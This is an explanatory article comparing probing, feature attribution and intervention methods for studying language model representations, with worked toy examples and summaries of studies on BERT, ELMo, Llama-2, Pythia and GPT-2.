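# Improving language models by intervening on their representations, compared with probing and attribution

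## Three ways to study a model's representations, and three things to ask of them

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. Between the input and the prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, and no programmer chose what they represent. Interpretability researchers study these numbers to find out how a model produces its output, and some also hope to use what they find to build a better model.

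Researchers have three main ways to study a model's representations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They can train a small classifier to read information out of the numbers (probing), score how much each number contributes to the output (attribution), or overwrite some of the numbers during a run and see what changes (intervention).

All of this takes more work than testing the model. In *Inducing Interpretable Causal Structures in Neural Networks* (2022), the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts uses a toy case to explain why it is worth doing. Potts imagines a model that classifies written-out numbers as even or odd. It gets "four", "twenty one", "thirty two", "thirty six" and "sixty three" right. But it only stores those five answers and outputs "odd" for everything else, so it fails on "twenty two". A second model looks up the last word of the number, which is enough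 to get "twenty two" right. It also outputs "odd" for any word missing from its list, so it fails on "sixteen". More tests might not have found these gaps, but anyone who can read the program sees them immediately. A neural network has no such readable program, so researchers have to reconstruct one from the numbers inside it.

### Representations, probes, attributions, interventions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector at every token position, mixing in information from other positions, so the vector for "bank" can differ between a sentence about rivers and one about money.

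Researchers call the numbers in these vectors activations. A representation is the vector of activations at one layer and one token position. The smaller version of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each vector, so a ten-token sentence gives 120 representations and about 92,000 activations. Activations change with every input, while the network's weights, which determine how each layer turns one set of vectors into the next, stay the same after training.

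A probe is a small model that predicts some property of the input from a representation. Belinkov (2022) describes the basic procedure, which is to generate representations with a trained model and train another classifier on them. To look for parts of speech, for example, a researcher runs many sentences through the model, stores each word's vector and correct tag, and fits a linear classifier to the pairs. The language model stays fixed, and researchers use the probe's accuracy to estimate how much the representation reveals about the property.

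Feature attribution scores how much each input or hidden unit contributes to the output on a particular example. Many of these methods use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the value of that input or unit changed slightly. When a classifier labels a sentence as positive or negative, the scores might show that most of the contribution came from the word "great".

An intervention sets an activation to a chosen value in the middle of a run and lets the rest of the computation continue. The researcher then compares the output with that of the undisturbed run. The value might be zero, random noise, or the value that the same activation takes on a different input. Researchers call the last of these an interchange intervention.

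### Does any unit hold 1 + 3?

The three methods can lead to different conclusions about the same network, and one of Potts's examples of this is small enough to check by hand. The network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and has a single hidden layer of three units, L1, L2 and L3. It has no token positions, and each unit holds one number instead of a vector. The network gets every sum right. For example, given 1, 3 and 5, it outputs 9.

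That leaves open how it does so. It might add all three numbers in one step, or it might first form the partial sum 1 + 3 and then add the 5. These are the facts, which the researcher does not yet know:

| Unit | What it computes | Value on 1, 3, 5 | Value on 4, 5, 6 | Its weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | z | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| L2 | x + y | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| L3 | x + y | 4 | 9 | 1 |

Suppose the researcher trains a probe on each unit, with x + y as the target. The probe fails on L1 and succeeds perfectly on both L2 and L3, so the network computes 1 + 3 in two places. But results like these are easy to misinterpret. Stanford's *Analysis Methods for NLU, Part 2* (2023) describes a scenario in which someone probes only L1 and L2, finds z in L1 and x + y in L2, and wrongly concludes that the network adds these two values to get its answer. L2 has a weight of zero in the output, so the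 network would add just as well without it.

Attribution reveals this mistake. Integrated gradients, a widely used attribution method, gives L1, L2 and L3 scores of 5, 0 and 4 on this input, using an input of all zeros as the comparison point. The scores add up to the network's output of 9, and L2's score of 0 shows that it contributed nothing. The scores don't show what each unit represents. L3's score shows that it contributed 4 to the output, but not that it holds 1 + 3, because a unit that held four times the first input would also have scored 4 here.

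For a swap, the researcher first runs the network on 4, 5, 6 and records the value of L3, which is 9. They then run it on 1, 3, 5 and replace L3's usual 4 with the 9. The output becomes 14, as expected if L3 supplies the sum of the first two numbers, since 4 + 5 has replaced 1 + 3 and the final 5 stays the same. A unit holding four times the first input would have carried over 16, and the output would have been 21. The same swap at L2 leaves the output at 9, and at L1 it gives 10.

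One swap is only one piece of evidence that L3 plays the role of the partial sum. Stanford's *Analysis NLU, Pt 4* explains that establishing this would require the network's output to match the prediction for every possible pair of inputs.

### Encoded, used, better

People often confuse three claims when they talk about what a model "knows". The first is that a representation encodes some information, meaning that a probe can recover it. The second is that the model uses that information, meaning that its output depends on it. The third is that changing the representation makes the model better.

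An intervention can succeed as an experiment but be useless or harmful as an edit. In the addition network, L2 and L3 both encode the partial sum, but the network uses only the copy in L3. Neither finding helps anyone improve the network, which already adds perfectly. The swap that supported the claim about L3 made the network output 14, which is the wrong answer to 1 + 3 + 5.

Potts's talk contains a similar grid. Its rows are probing, feature attribution and causal abstraction, and its columns are characterising representations, causal inference and improved models. Causal abstraction is the most demanding form of the intervention approach. The researcher writes a small symbolic program as a hypothesis about the network, makes corresponding swaps in the program and the network, and checks whether the effects always match. The verdicts below are those Potts gave in words a year later, when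 he had widened the bottom row to intervention-based methods in general. The verdict on whether attribution leads to better models comes from Stanford's *Analysis Methods for NLU, Part 3* (2023). The others come from Stanford's *Analysis Methods for NLU, Part 1* (2023).

| | Characterises representations | Supports causal inference | Leads to improved models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Yes, very well | No | Unclear |
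| Feature attribution | Only faintly | Yes, for some methods | No clear direct path |
| Causal abstraction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The addition network explains most of the first two columns, but the third needs more explanation. Probing gets an "unclear" because the obvious way to turn a probe into a training method may not work. One could train the network both to add and to make L2 encode x + y. But a network with the weights above already meets the second goal, and its output still doesn't depend on L2. Developers can get ideas from attribution scores, but they then have to devise a separate change to the model. Causal abstraction gets a "yes" because the program predicts what the network should output after a swap. If the network outputs something else, the difference can serve as an error signal for further training. Potts and his colleagues call this method interchange intervention training.

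Intervention's favourable verdicts on all three questions call for some caution, particularly since Potts says openly that he helped to develop these methods and favours them. Two of the verdicts also depend on conditions that real models rarely meet. Even the addition network accepts infinitely many inputs, so nobody can run every possible swap, and in practice the causal guarantee becomes good evidence from a sample. Researchers also need a hypothesis and a place in the network to test it before they can run a swap. A Stanford blog post on causal abstraction describes the number of candidate places in a modern network as "astronomically large" and recommends probes and attribution scores to narrow the search. If researchers work this way, the three methods look more like steps in the same investigation than competitors. In the addition network, for example, attribution would rule out L2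 and a probe would then point to L3.

The "yes" under improved models holds only if the researcher is free to retrain the network. It also depends more than any other verdict on what "improved" means.

The interpretability lecture from Stanford (2025) still sorts the methods for studying a model's internal structure into the same three groups: probing, feature attribution and causal intervention.

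### What counts as a better model

The usual measure is accuracy, the share of unseen test examples that the model gets right. A model is robust if it stays accurate when the kind of input changes or when an adversary chooses the inputs. It is more controllable if its developer can change one behaviour without changing the others, and more interpretable if its internal parts correspond to concepts that a person can name. Potts writes in *Analysis methods in NLP* that an analysis should also reveal unwanted biases. In *Causal abstractions of neural networks*, Potts (2021) argues that questions of fairness, bias, reliability and robustness are all hard to settle without guarantees about how a model will behave.

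A model can improve on one of these counts without improving on another. The Stanford blog post reports that some models with perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs still depart from the symbolic program when researchers swap activations. Training could bring such a model closer to the program, but a user who saw only its answers to ordinary test questions would notice no difference. Whether that counts as progress depends on what the user needs. It may hardly matter if the inputs after deployment resemble the test inputs, but it may matter a good deal if they don't, because the model's agreement with the program on the test set could depend on something that fails on other inputs, as with the two even/odd models.

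Another standard is systematic generalisation, which means correct behaviour on new combinations of familiar parts. It is much of the reason semanticists, the linguists who study meaning, are interested in this research. In a 1988 critique of connectionism, then the name for research on neural networks as models of the mind, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that linguistic abilities are systematic, in that understanding some sentences is "intrinsically connected" to understanding certain others. Anyone who understands "Sandy loves the puppy" also understands "The puppy loves Sandy". One common explanation is compositionality, which means that speakers work out the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. They can therefore reuse the same parts in a new order without extra effort.

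We have no such assurance about neural networks. Potts shows a sentiment classifier that correctly labels "They sell a mean apple pie" as positive but labels "She sells a mean apple pie" as negative, although changing the pronoun should not affect the sentiment.

For a semanticist, the search for 1 + 3 is a small version of a question about phrases. A network that handles "Sandy loves the puppy" may have built an intermediate result for "the puppy" that it can reuse in any other sentence, much as L3 holds a partial sum to which the network can add any third number. Or it may have learned a regularity that happens to work for the sentences in its training data but breaks when the pronoun changes.

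## Decoding experiments: what a probe shows and what it leaves open

Researchers who want to know whether a network computes a separate result for the phrase "the puppy" often start with a probe, because probes take the least work. They choose a property, such as whether a word belongs to a noun phrase, train the probe on sentences labelled for that property, and test it on new sentences.

A probe's score is hard to interpret on its own. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. If 80% of the words have the same label, a classifier that always guesses that label scores 80. Researchers also fit probes to copies of the network with random weights, and these can do well because even random layers pass on a lot of information about the input. Only the margin over such baselines is evidence of what the network learned in training.

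The researcher also has to decide in advance what to look for. This is usually a property that already has a labelled dataset, often in English only.

### Syntax in BERT's layers

Older language software tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out who did what to whom, and finally determined which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used probes to test whether this information appears in a similar order in BERT. They used eight labelling tasks and the larger, 24-layer version of BERT. The probe received only the vectors for the words being labelled, so any information it had about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

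Information about a word can be spread over several layers, so the researchers trained a series of probes. The first used only the initial word vectors, before any layer had mixed in context. The second added layer 1, the third added layer 2, and so on. A layer's gain is how much the score improves when that layer is added, and the "expected layer" for a task is the average layer number, weighted by these gains. If layer 1 added 6 points, layer 2 added 3 and layer 3 added 1, the expected layer would be (1×6 + 2×3 + 3×1) / 10 = 1.5.

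As in the old software, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. But this order holds only on average. Given "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on early layers labelled Toronto as a place. In later layers, once the probes had identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked", the label changed to an organisation, the sports team. Tenney and colleagues warn that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it.

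Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole sentence trees. In "The puppy that Sandy loves barks", the words "loves" and "barks" are neighbours, but "barks" belongs with "puppy". In a tree that links each word to the word it depends on, "puppy" and "barks" are one step apart and "loves" and "barks" are two. The structural probe learns a matrix B that transforms every word's vector h, so that the squared distance between two transformed vectors approximates the number of steps between the words:

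‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ steps between word i and word j

*A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) explains that a standard algorithm can then recover the tree from the predicted distances. Hewitt and Manning found such a transformation for BERT and for ELMo, a slightly older language model, but not for their baselines.

It is less clear what the transformation picks up. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility that structural probes rely on surface cues instead of abstract syntax. These cues could include how far apart the words are in the sentence and how predictable each word is.

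### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe is itself a trained model, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned and not what the representation encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a control task to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part-of-speech tag, so that "puppy" might count as a verb in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

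They tried several probes on the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost identically on the real tags. But the large probe learned random tags nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer helped, but dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

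Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer (97.2) than from its second (96.6), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut.

A simple probe may miss some information about syntax. When the task was to predict which word each word depends on, the most accurate probes had hidden layers, even after tuning for selectivity.

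Other researchers have tried to measure the probe's complexity directly. Belinkov describes a proposal by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov to use the minimum description length of the labels, which is the length of the shortest message that would convey them to someone who already has the representations. The message can be short if a simple rule connects the representations to the labels, but it has to be long if the recipient needs a complicated probe or many corrections. A probe that memorises random tags may therefore be accurate and still score poorly.

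Tiago Pimentel and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, which is how much a representation reduces our uncertainty about a property. On this view, researchers should use the most complex probe they can, because a weaker one may miss information that is there. But the input sentence contains the information too. As Hewitt and Liang point out, if a representation preserves everything in the sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. The probe's success would then tell us little about what the network has done with the sentence.

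These proposals partly answer different questions. Pimentel's argument is about whether the information is present at all, while description length measures how easy it is to extract. *Pareto Probing* (2020), which Pimentel co-wrote, recommends judging probes on both accuracy and complexity, since researchers can game either measure on its own.

Control tasks have their own weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe based on prompts reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot help with a random task. For example, a representation that identifies the word "puppy" helps a probe look up the random tag assigned to that word.

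Researchers still use control tasks, but adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

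### Information the network doesn't need

Even a perfectly selective probe can find information that the network does not use. Unit L2 in the addition network held the partial sum, but its weight in the output was zero. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that trained language networks can also encode properties that their task does not require.

The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers built a training set of 69,652 sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose between the three answers. They trained one network on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both for tense. In one architecture, the probe scored 82.8% on the past-tense network and 82.9% on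 the ordinary one, where guessing would give 50%. Probing for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object gave similar results.

Both networks started with word vectors that already contained information about tense, which partly explains this result. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and still about the same for both networks.

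An artificial task showed this more clearly. A network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the c with accuracy well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units encoded less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that spare capacity partly explains why it was encoded.

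These were small networks that predate transformers, so the exact scores matter little today. But a high probing score still doesn't show that a network uses the property for its task. A stricter test is to erase the information and see whether performance suffers. If it doesn't, the network did not need the information.

### Why an accurate probe can point in the wrong direction

A probe can also fail when the network does use the information. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) traces one such failure to how researchers fit the probe.

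Regression probes predict a number, such as a birth year, instead of a label. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Together the weights form a vector, but its direction may not be where the network stores the number. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimise the squared prediction error. Ridge regression adds a penalty of strength λ for large weights, which is a form of regularisation.

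The effect of the penalty is easiest to see after rotating the activations onto their principal components, which are perpendicular directions with no correlation between them. The best weight for each direction then doesn't depend on the others. Take one direction and n examples. Let zⱼ be the activation of example j along this direction and fⱼ the number to predict, with both measured from their averages. The probe chooses the weight w that minimises

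Σ(w·zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σzⱼ² + λ) = Σzⱼfⱼ. Dividing both sides by n turns the sums into a variance and a covariance, so

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

Without a penalty, λ is zero, so the weight is the covariance divided by the variance. A direction along which the activations barely vary can then get a very large weight, even if its covariance with the target is tiny.

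Suppose there are 400 examples and the target has a variance of 1. The network uses direction A and ignores direction B:

| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4 | 0.0001 |
| Covariance with the target | 1 | 0.0005 |
| Weight without a penalty | 0.25 | 5 |
| Weight with λ = 4 | 0.249 | 0.050 |

B's covariance could easily be due to chance. For an unrelated direction, chance typically produces a covariance of about the product of the two standard deviations divided by √n, here 0.01 × 1 / 20 = 0.0005. Yet without a penalty, B gets 20 times the weight of A.

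The probe can still predict well, because B varies so little that a weight of 5 typically shifts the prediction by only 0.05, while A typically shifts it by 0.5. But the weight vector points almost entirely along B. If a researcher swaps activations along this vector between two inputs, only about 0.25% of their difference along A carries over, so the output hardly changes. With the penalty, about 96% carries over.

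Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, Meta's 2023 language model. They gave it 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and fitted probes for the birth year to the layer 8 vector at the last token of the name. They then copied the activation along the probe's direction from one person's prompt to another's, for instance from someone born in the 1980s to someone born in the 1920s. If the model uses that direction for birth years, its predicted decade for the second person should move towards the 1980s. The intervention loss is the average squared gap between the decade the model predicts after this change and the birth decade of the person whose activation was copied.

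For comparison, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction from the results of such swaps.

| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Intervention loss | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

Intervening on the direction that was best for reading the birth year did not help change it. The loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. That direction was almost perpendicular to the one DAS found.

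Testing on new data would have revealed the problem with this probe, since its error rose from 0.05 on the training examples to 0.38 on held-out ones. The ridge probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. But testing on held-out data doesn't always reveal the problem. The researchers also studied a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process. In that model, the probe without a penalty was about ten times more accurate on held-out examples than the ridge probe, yet interventions along its direction still had almost no effect.

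The researchers needed interventions to find the good ridge regression probe, because they tried a range of penalties and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss. Ridge regression therefore doesn't turn probing into a causal method. Even with the best penalty, about half of the original loss remained. They tested only one large language model, and their theory covers regression probes, while most probes in practice are classifiers. They do establish that a probe's direction can be wrong even when its predictions are excellent and the network has a usable direction for the same information.

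### Readable from step 1,000

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tracks the gap between reading an answer from a model's activations and changing the model's output over the course of training. Xun tested six sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using eight published training snapshots of each, from step 1,000 to step 143,000. On four families of tasks, Xun measured how well a probe could read the answer from the activations, how well the model's own output distinguished right from wrong answers, and whether adding the probe's direction to the activations made the right answer more likely. For comparison, Xun also added random directions of the same size.

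The probe's AUROC was at least 0.990 at every model size from the first snapshot onwards. The models' own outputs improved much more slowly. In the largest model, their AUROC rose from 0.524, close to chance, to 0.909 at the end of training. Adding the probe's direction had no more effect than adding a random one in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and snapshot. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it made the right answer less likely. The only clear improvement was in the largest model at step 8,000, and it had disappeared by step 16,000.

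Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal. The evidence for early readability is strong on these tasks, but the probes were already near their ceiling at the first snapshot, so the study cannot show when the information first appeared. The evidence about causation is harder to interpret because the probe's direction almost never became causal. The largest effect was no bigger than the measurement noise for the three largest models, so a small real effect could have gone unnoticed. Chance alone would also put about two of the 48 results outside Xun's range for no effect.

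Xun preregistered two hypotheses about how the onset of control changes with model size and with training, and the results for both were indeterminate. A replication on two sizes of OLMo-2, another open model family, gave weaker results in the same direction.

A simpler explanation for some of the null results is that the information may have reached the models' outputs by a route other than the probe's direction, as with the birth-year probe in Llama. It must have reached them somehow, because the outputs came to reflect the right answer. Xun's results are therefore better evidence against steering with probe directions than against the models' use of the information.

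### Cheap, broad and useful for monitoring

For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information a probe finds. A linear probe that sorts BERT's 768-number vectors into 45 parts of speech has only about 35,000 weights to fit, and researchers can store the activations once and reuse them for every property they have labels for. This makes probes a good way to survey a model before spending time on interventions. Belinkov adds that probes can help developers choose between representations for a new task, where the choice depends on how easily the new system can extract the information, regardless of how the original model used it.

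Probes are also useful for monitoring. A developer who wants a warning when a model processes a certain kind of request needs a signal that reliably accompanies such requests, even if that signal doesn't affect the model's answer. Xun argues that the Pythia results therefore support using probes for monitoring, even though the probes failed as tools for intervention.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found a similar split in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Munigety used a sparse autoencoder rather than probes. This is a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these features responded strongly to particular names. When Munigety changed the prompts, the features' influence on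 the output could weaken substantially even where they still responded to the same names. Even on the original prompts, the model still got 98% right after Munigety removed fifteen of these features at once. The evidence comes from one small model and one task, but it shows why a feature that is good for monitoring can be a poor target for editing.

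## Attribution: scoring how much each part contributes to an output

Attribution methods start from one number that the model produces, such as its score for "Mary" as the next word, and divide the credit for that number among the inputs or hidden units. By contrast, researchers can train and score a probe without looking at the model's output.

The simplest method uses the gradient of the output at the input being studied. In a linear model, multiplying an input's gradient by the input's value gives its exact contribution. Neural networks aren't linear, so the gradient can be zero even for an input that contributes to the output.

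### From gradients to integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The output therefore rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 from then on. The gradient at x = 2 is 0, so x gets no credit, even though x is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

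Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a path instead of measuring it at one point. The researcher picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or a vector of zeros. The path runs in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x, and input i gets the score

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. Its average is 1/2, and x increases by 2, so the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1. For a real network, researchers approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations.

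Sundararajan and colleagues defended the method with axioms because experiments could not settle whether the method or the model was at fault when an attribution looked wrong. One axiom, sensitivity, requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates it in the example above. Completeness, a stronger axiom, requires the scores to add up to the difference between the outputs on the input and the baseline. A third axiom, implementation invariance, requires identical scores for any two networks that give the same output on every input.

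Implementation invariance suits someone who wants to know which inputs mattered, but it limits what input scores can show about a network's internal steps. Inputs of 1, 3 and 5 get scores of 1, 3 and 5 whether a network adds them in one step or computes 1 + 3 first. To study the steps, researchers have to score hidden units, which they do by treating the hidden layer as the input to the rest of the network.

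### Is the score a causal effect?

Potts and his co-authors argued in 2021 that integrated gradients, unlike probing, has an "unambiguous causal interpretation". The gradient at each point on the path from the baseline is the effect of a tiny intervention that increases one unit while holding the others fixed. Integrated gradients averages these effects and multiplies the average by the unit's change from its baseline.

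A unit's integrated-gradients score can differ from the effect of setting that unit back to its baseline, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose F = x₁·x₂, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). Along the straight path from baseline to input, the gradient for x₁ equals x₂, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 and averages 1/2. The same holds for x₂, so each input scores 1/2. But setting either input back to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Completeness makes this mismatch unavoidable, because the scores must add up to the total change in output, which is 1, while the two separate effects add up to 2.

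Two other functions give the same scores at the same input:

| Function | Output at (1, 1) | Score of each input | Drop in output when one input is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂ | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂ | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The score matches the effect of the single intervention only in the middle row, where the inputs don't interact. The two agree whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each unit, as in the addition network. They also agree when only one unit differs from its baseline, because by completeness that unit's score must equal the whole change in output. Researchers can't count on either condition for a hidden unit in a transformer, because later layers combine units in many ways.

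In the bottom row, however, the scores of 1/2 are more informative than a single intervention. Each input can stand in for the other, so a researcher who removed them one at a time would see no effect and might conclude that neither mattered.

A score of zero can also mislead. The function min(x₁, x₂) returns the smaller of two numbers. At the input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit and x₂ none, yet setting x₂ to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley method, the basis of the attribution tool SHAP, gives each input 1/2. It switches the inputs from baseline to actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output each input causes. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective".

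### What one number leaves out

A researcher could learn little about a unit's role from its score, even if the score matched the intervention perfectly. Potts and his co-authors describe a network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2. One hidden unit holds 3 + 4 and another holds 5 + 2, so integrated gradients gives both a score of 7. The researcher can tell them apart by replacing each unit's value, one at a time, with its value from a run on 1, 1, 5 and 2. Replacing the first unit's value changes it from 7 to 2 and lowers the output from 14 to 9. The second unit holds 7 in both runs, so replacing its value doesn't change the output.

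The score also leaves out what the network combines the unit with. The three functions in the table multiply their inputs, average them, or let one replace the other, but each function gives both inputs a score of 1/2, so the scores don't show which function was used.

Potts and his co-authors don't regard this as a flaw in integrated gradients, which they found useful for locating important representations. They applied the method to a BERT model that judged whether one sentence followed from another, using sentence pairs that differed at only one position. The representations above that position got higher scores than those above a randomly chosen position where the sentences matched. Swapping activations also tended to have the predicted effect where scores were high, but the researchers needed the swaps to find out what information the representations held.

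### When attribution is no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* what a user can learn from attribution scores about how a model behaves near a particular input. For example, someone whose loan application failed may want to know whether a slightly higher credit score would help. Their theorem covers any method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of the inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function.

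The idea behind the proof is visible with one input. Compare three functions that all equal 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 2:

| Function | Score at x = 2 | Gradient at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat | 1 | 0 |
| Rises steadily | 1 | 1/2 |
| Rises to 2 at x = 1, then falls | 1 | −1 |

Completeness forces all three scores to be 1, so a user who sees only the score can't tell whether increasing x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The gradient correctly shows which, although it failed on the first function earlier. Integrated gradients accounts for the total change in output from the baseline to the input, while the gradient describes the effect of a small further change in x.

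Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same construction works for networks in general. For any behaviour near the input and any score, a moderately flexible class of networks contains a network with both. Whatever rule a user applies to the scores to decide which of two behaviours a network has, the rule's worst-case rates of correct answers for the two behaviours add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

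This is a worst-case result, and attribution might work better on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. So Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets of tables and images. They tested whether attribution scores could be used to predict if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method beat guessing on images. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out.

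These results concern small changes to input features. Interpretability researchers more often ask what would happen if a hidden activation took the value it has on a quite different input. The theorem doesn't show that attribution fails to answer that question, but the product example shows that completeness doesn't guarantee it will succeed.

### Methods that agree with each other

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attribution with intervention inside GPT-2 small. Like Munigety, they used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's layer 7 activations into 32,768 features, most of which are inactive on any given input.

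They trained a small neural network as a probe to predict the sentiment of film reviews from 116 of these features, and scored each feature's contribution to the probe's prediction. They then increased each feature in GPT-2 itself and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives rank correlations between the scores and these effects, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

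| Method | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Gradient × distance from baseline | 0.197 | −0.031 |

Only the first two correlations for size were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The methods agreed with each other much better, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that the methods have found the causes. This is reasonable because all three methods analysed the same probe and compared each sentence with the same background data, so they could easily share errors.

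The results for direction look worse than they are because the scores were averaged across sentences. This is easiest to see with the linear probe in the same study, where a feature's averaged score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average activation in the test sentences and in the background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same dataset, so this difference is mostly noise and its sign is nearly random. Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem and did better on direction, but the average correlations among active features were still only 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural one.

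The scores measure what contributes to the probe's output, while the interventions measure effects on GPT-2. If the probe relies on features that GPT-2 ignores, even a perfect attribution of the probe would predict those effects badly. The study is therefore a better test of whether a probe's attributions identify causes in the model than of attribution itself.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP scores identified the changed features with an AUROC of 0.792. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.520, barely above chance. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so none stands out.

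### Attribution as a shortcut to intervention

Researchers who use attribution on language models often defend it as a way to estimate, with less computation, what an intervention would show. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) explains that testing k components on n inputs by intervening directly takes on the order of n × k runs. A thousand components and a thousand inputs would need about a million runs.

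Attribution patching avoids most of these runs. The researcher runs the model on the base input, the one under study, and on a source input that supplies the replacement activations. One backward pass then gives the gradient of the output with respect to every activation at once. For each activation a, the estimated effect of the swap is

(a on the source input − a on the base input) × gradient at the base input

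This method estimates the effect of a single intervention, which integrated gradients does not. On x₁·x₂, with (1, 1) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, it predicts that swapping x₁ changes the output by −1, which is exactly right. But it brings back the flat-region problem. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with x = 2 as the base and 0 as the source, it predicts no change, although the output would fall by 1.

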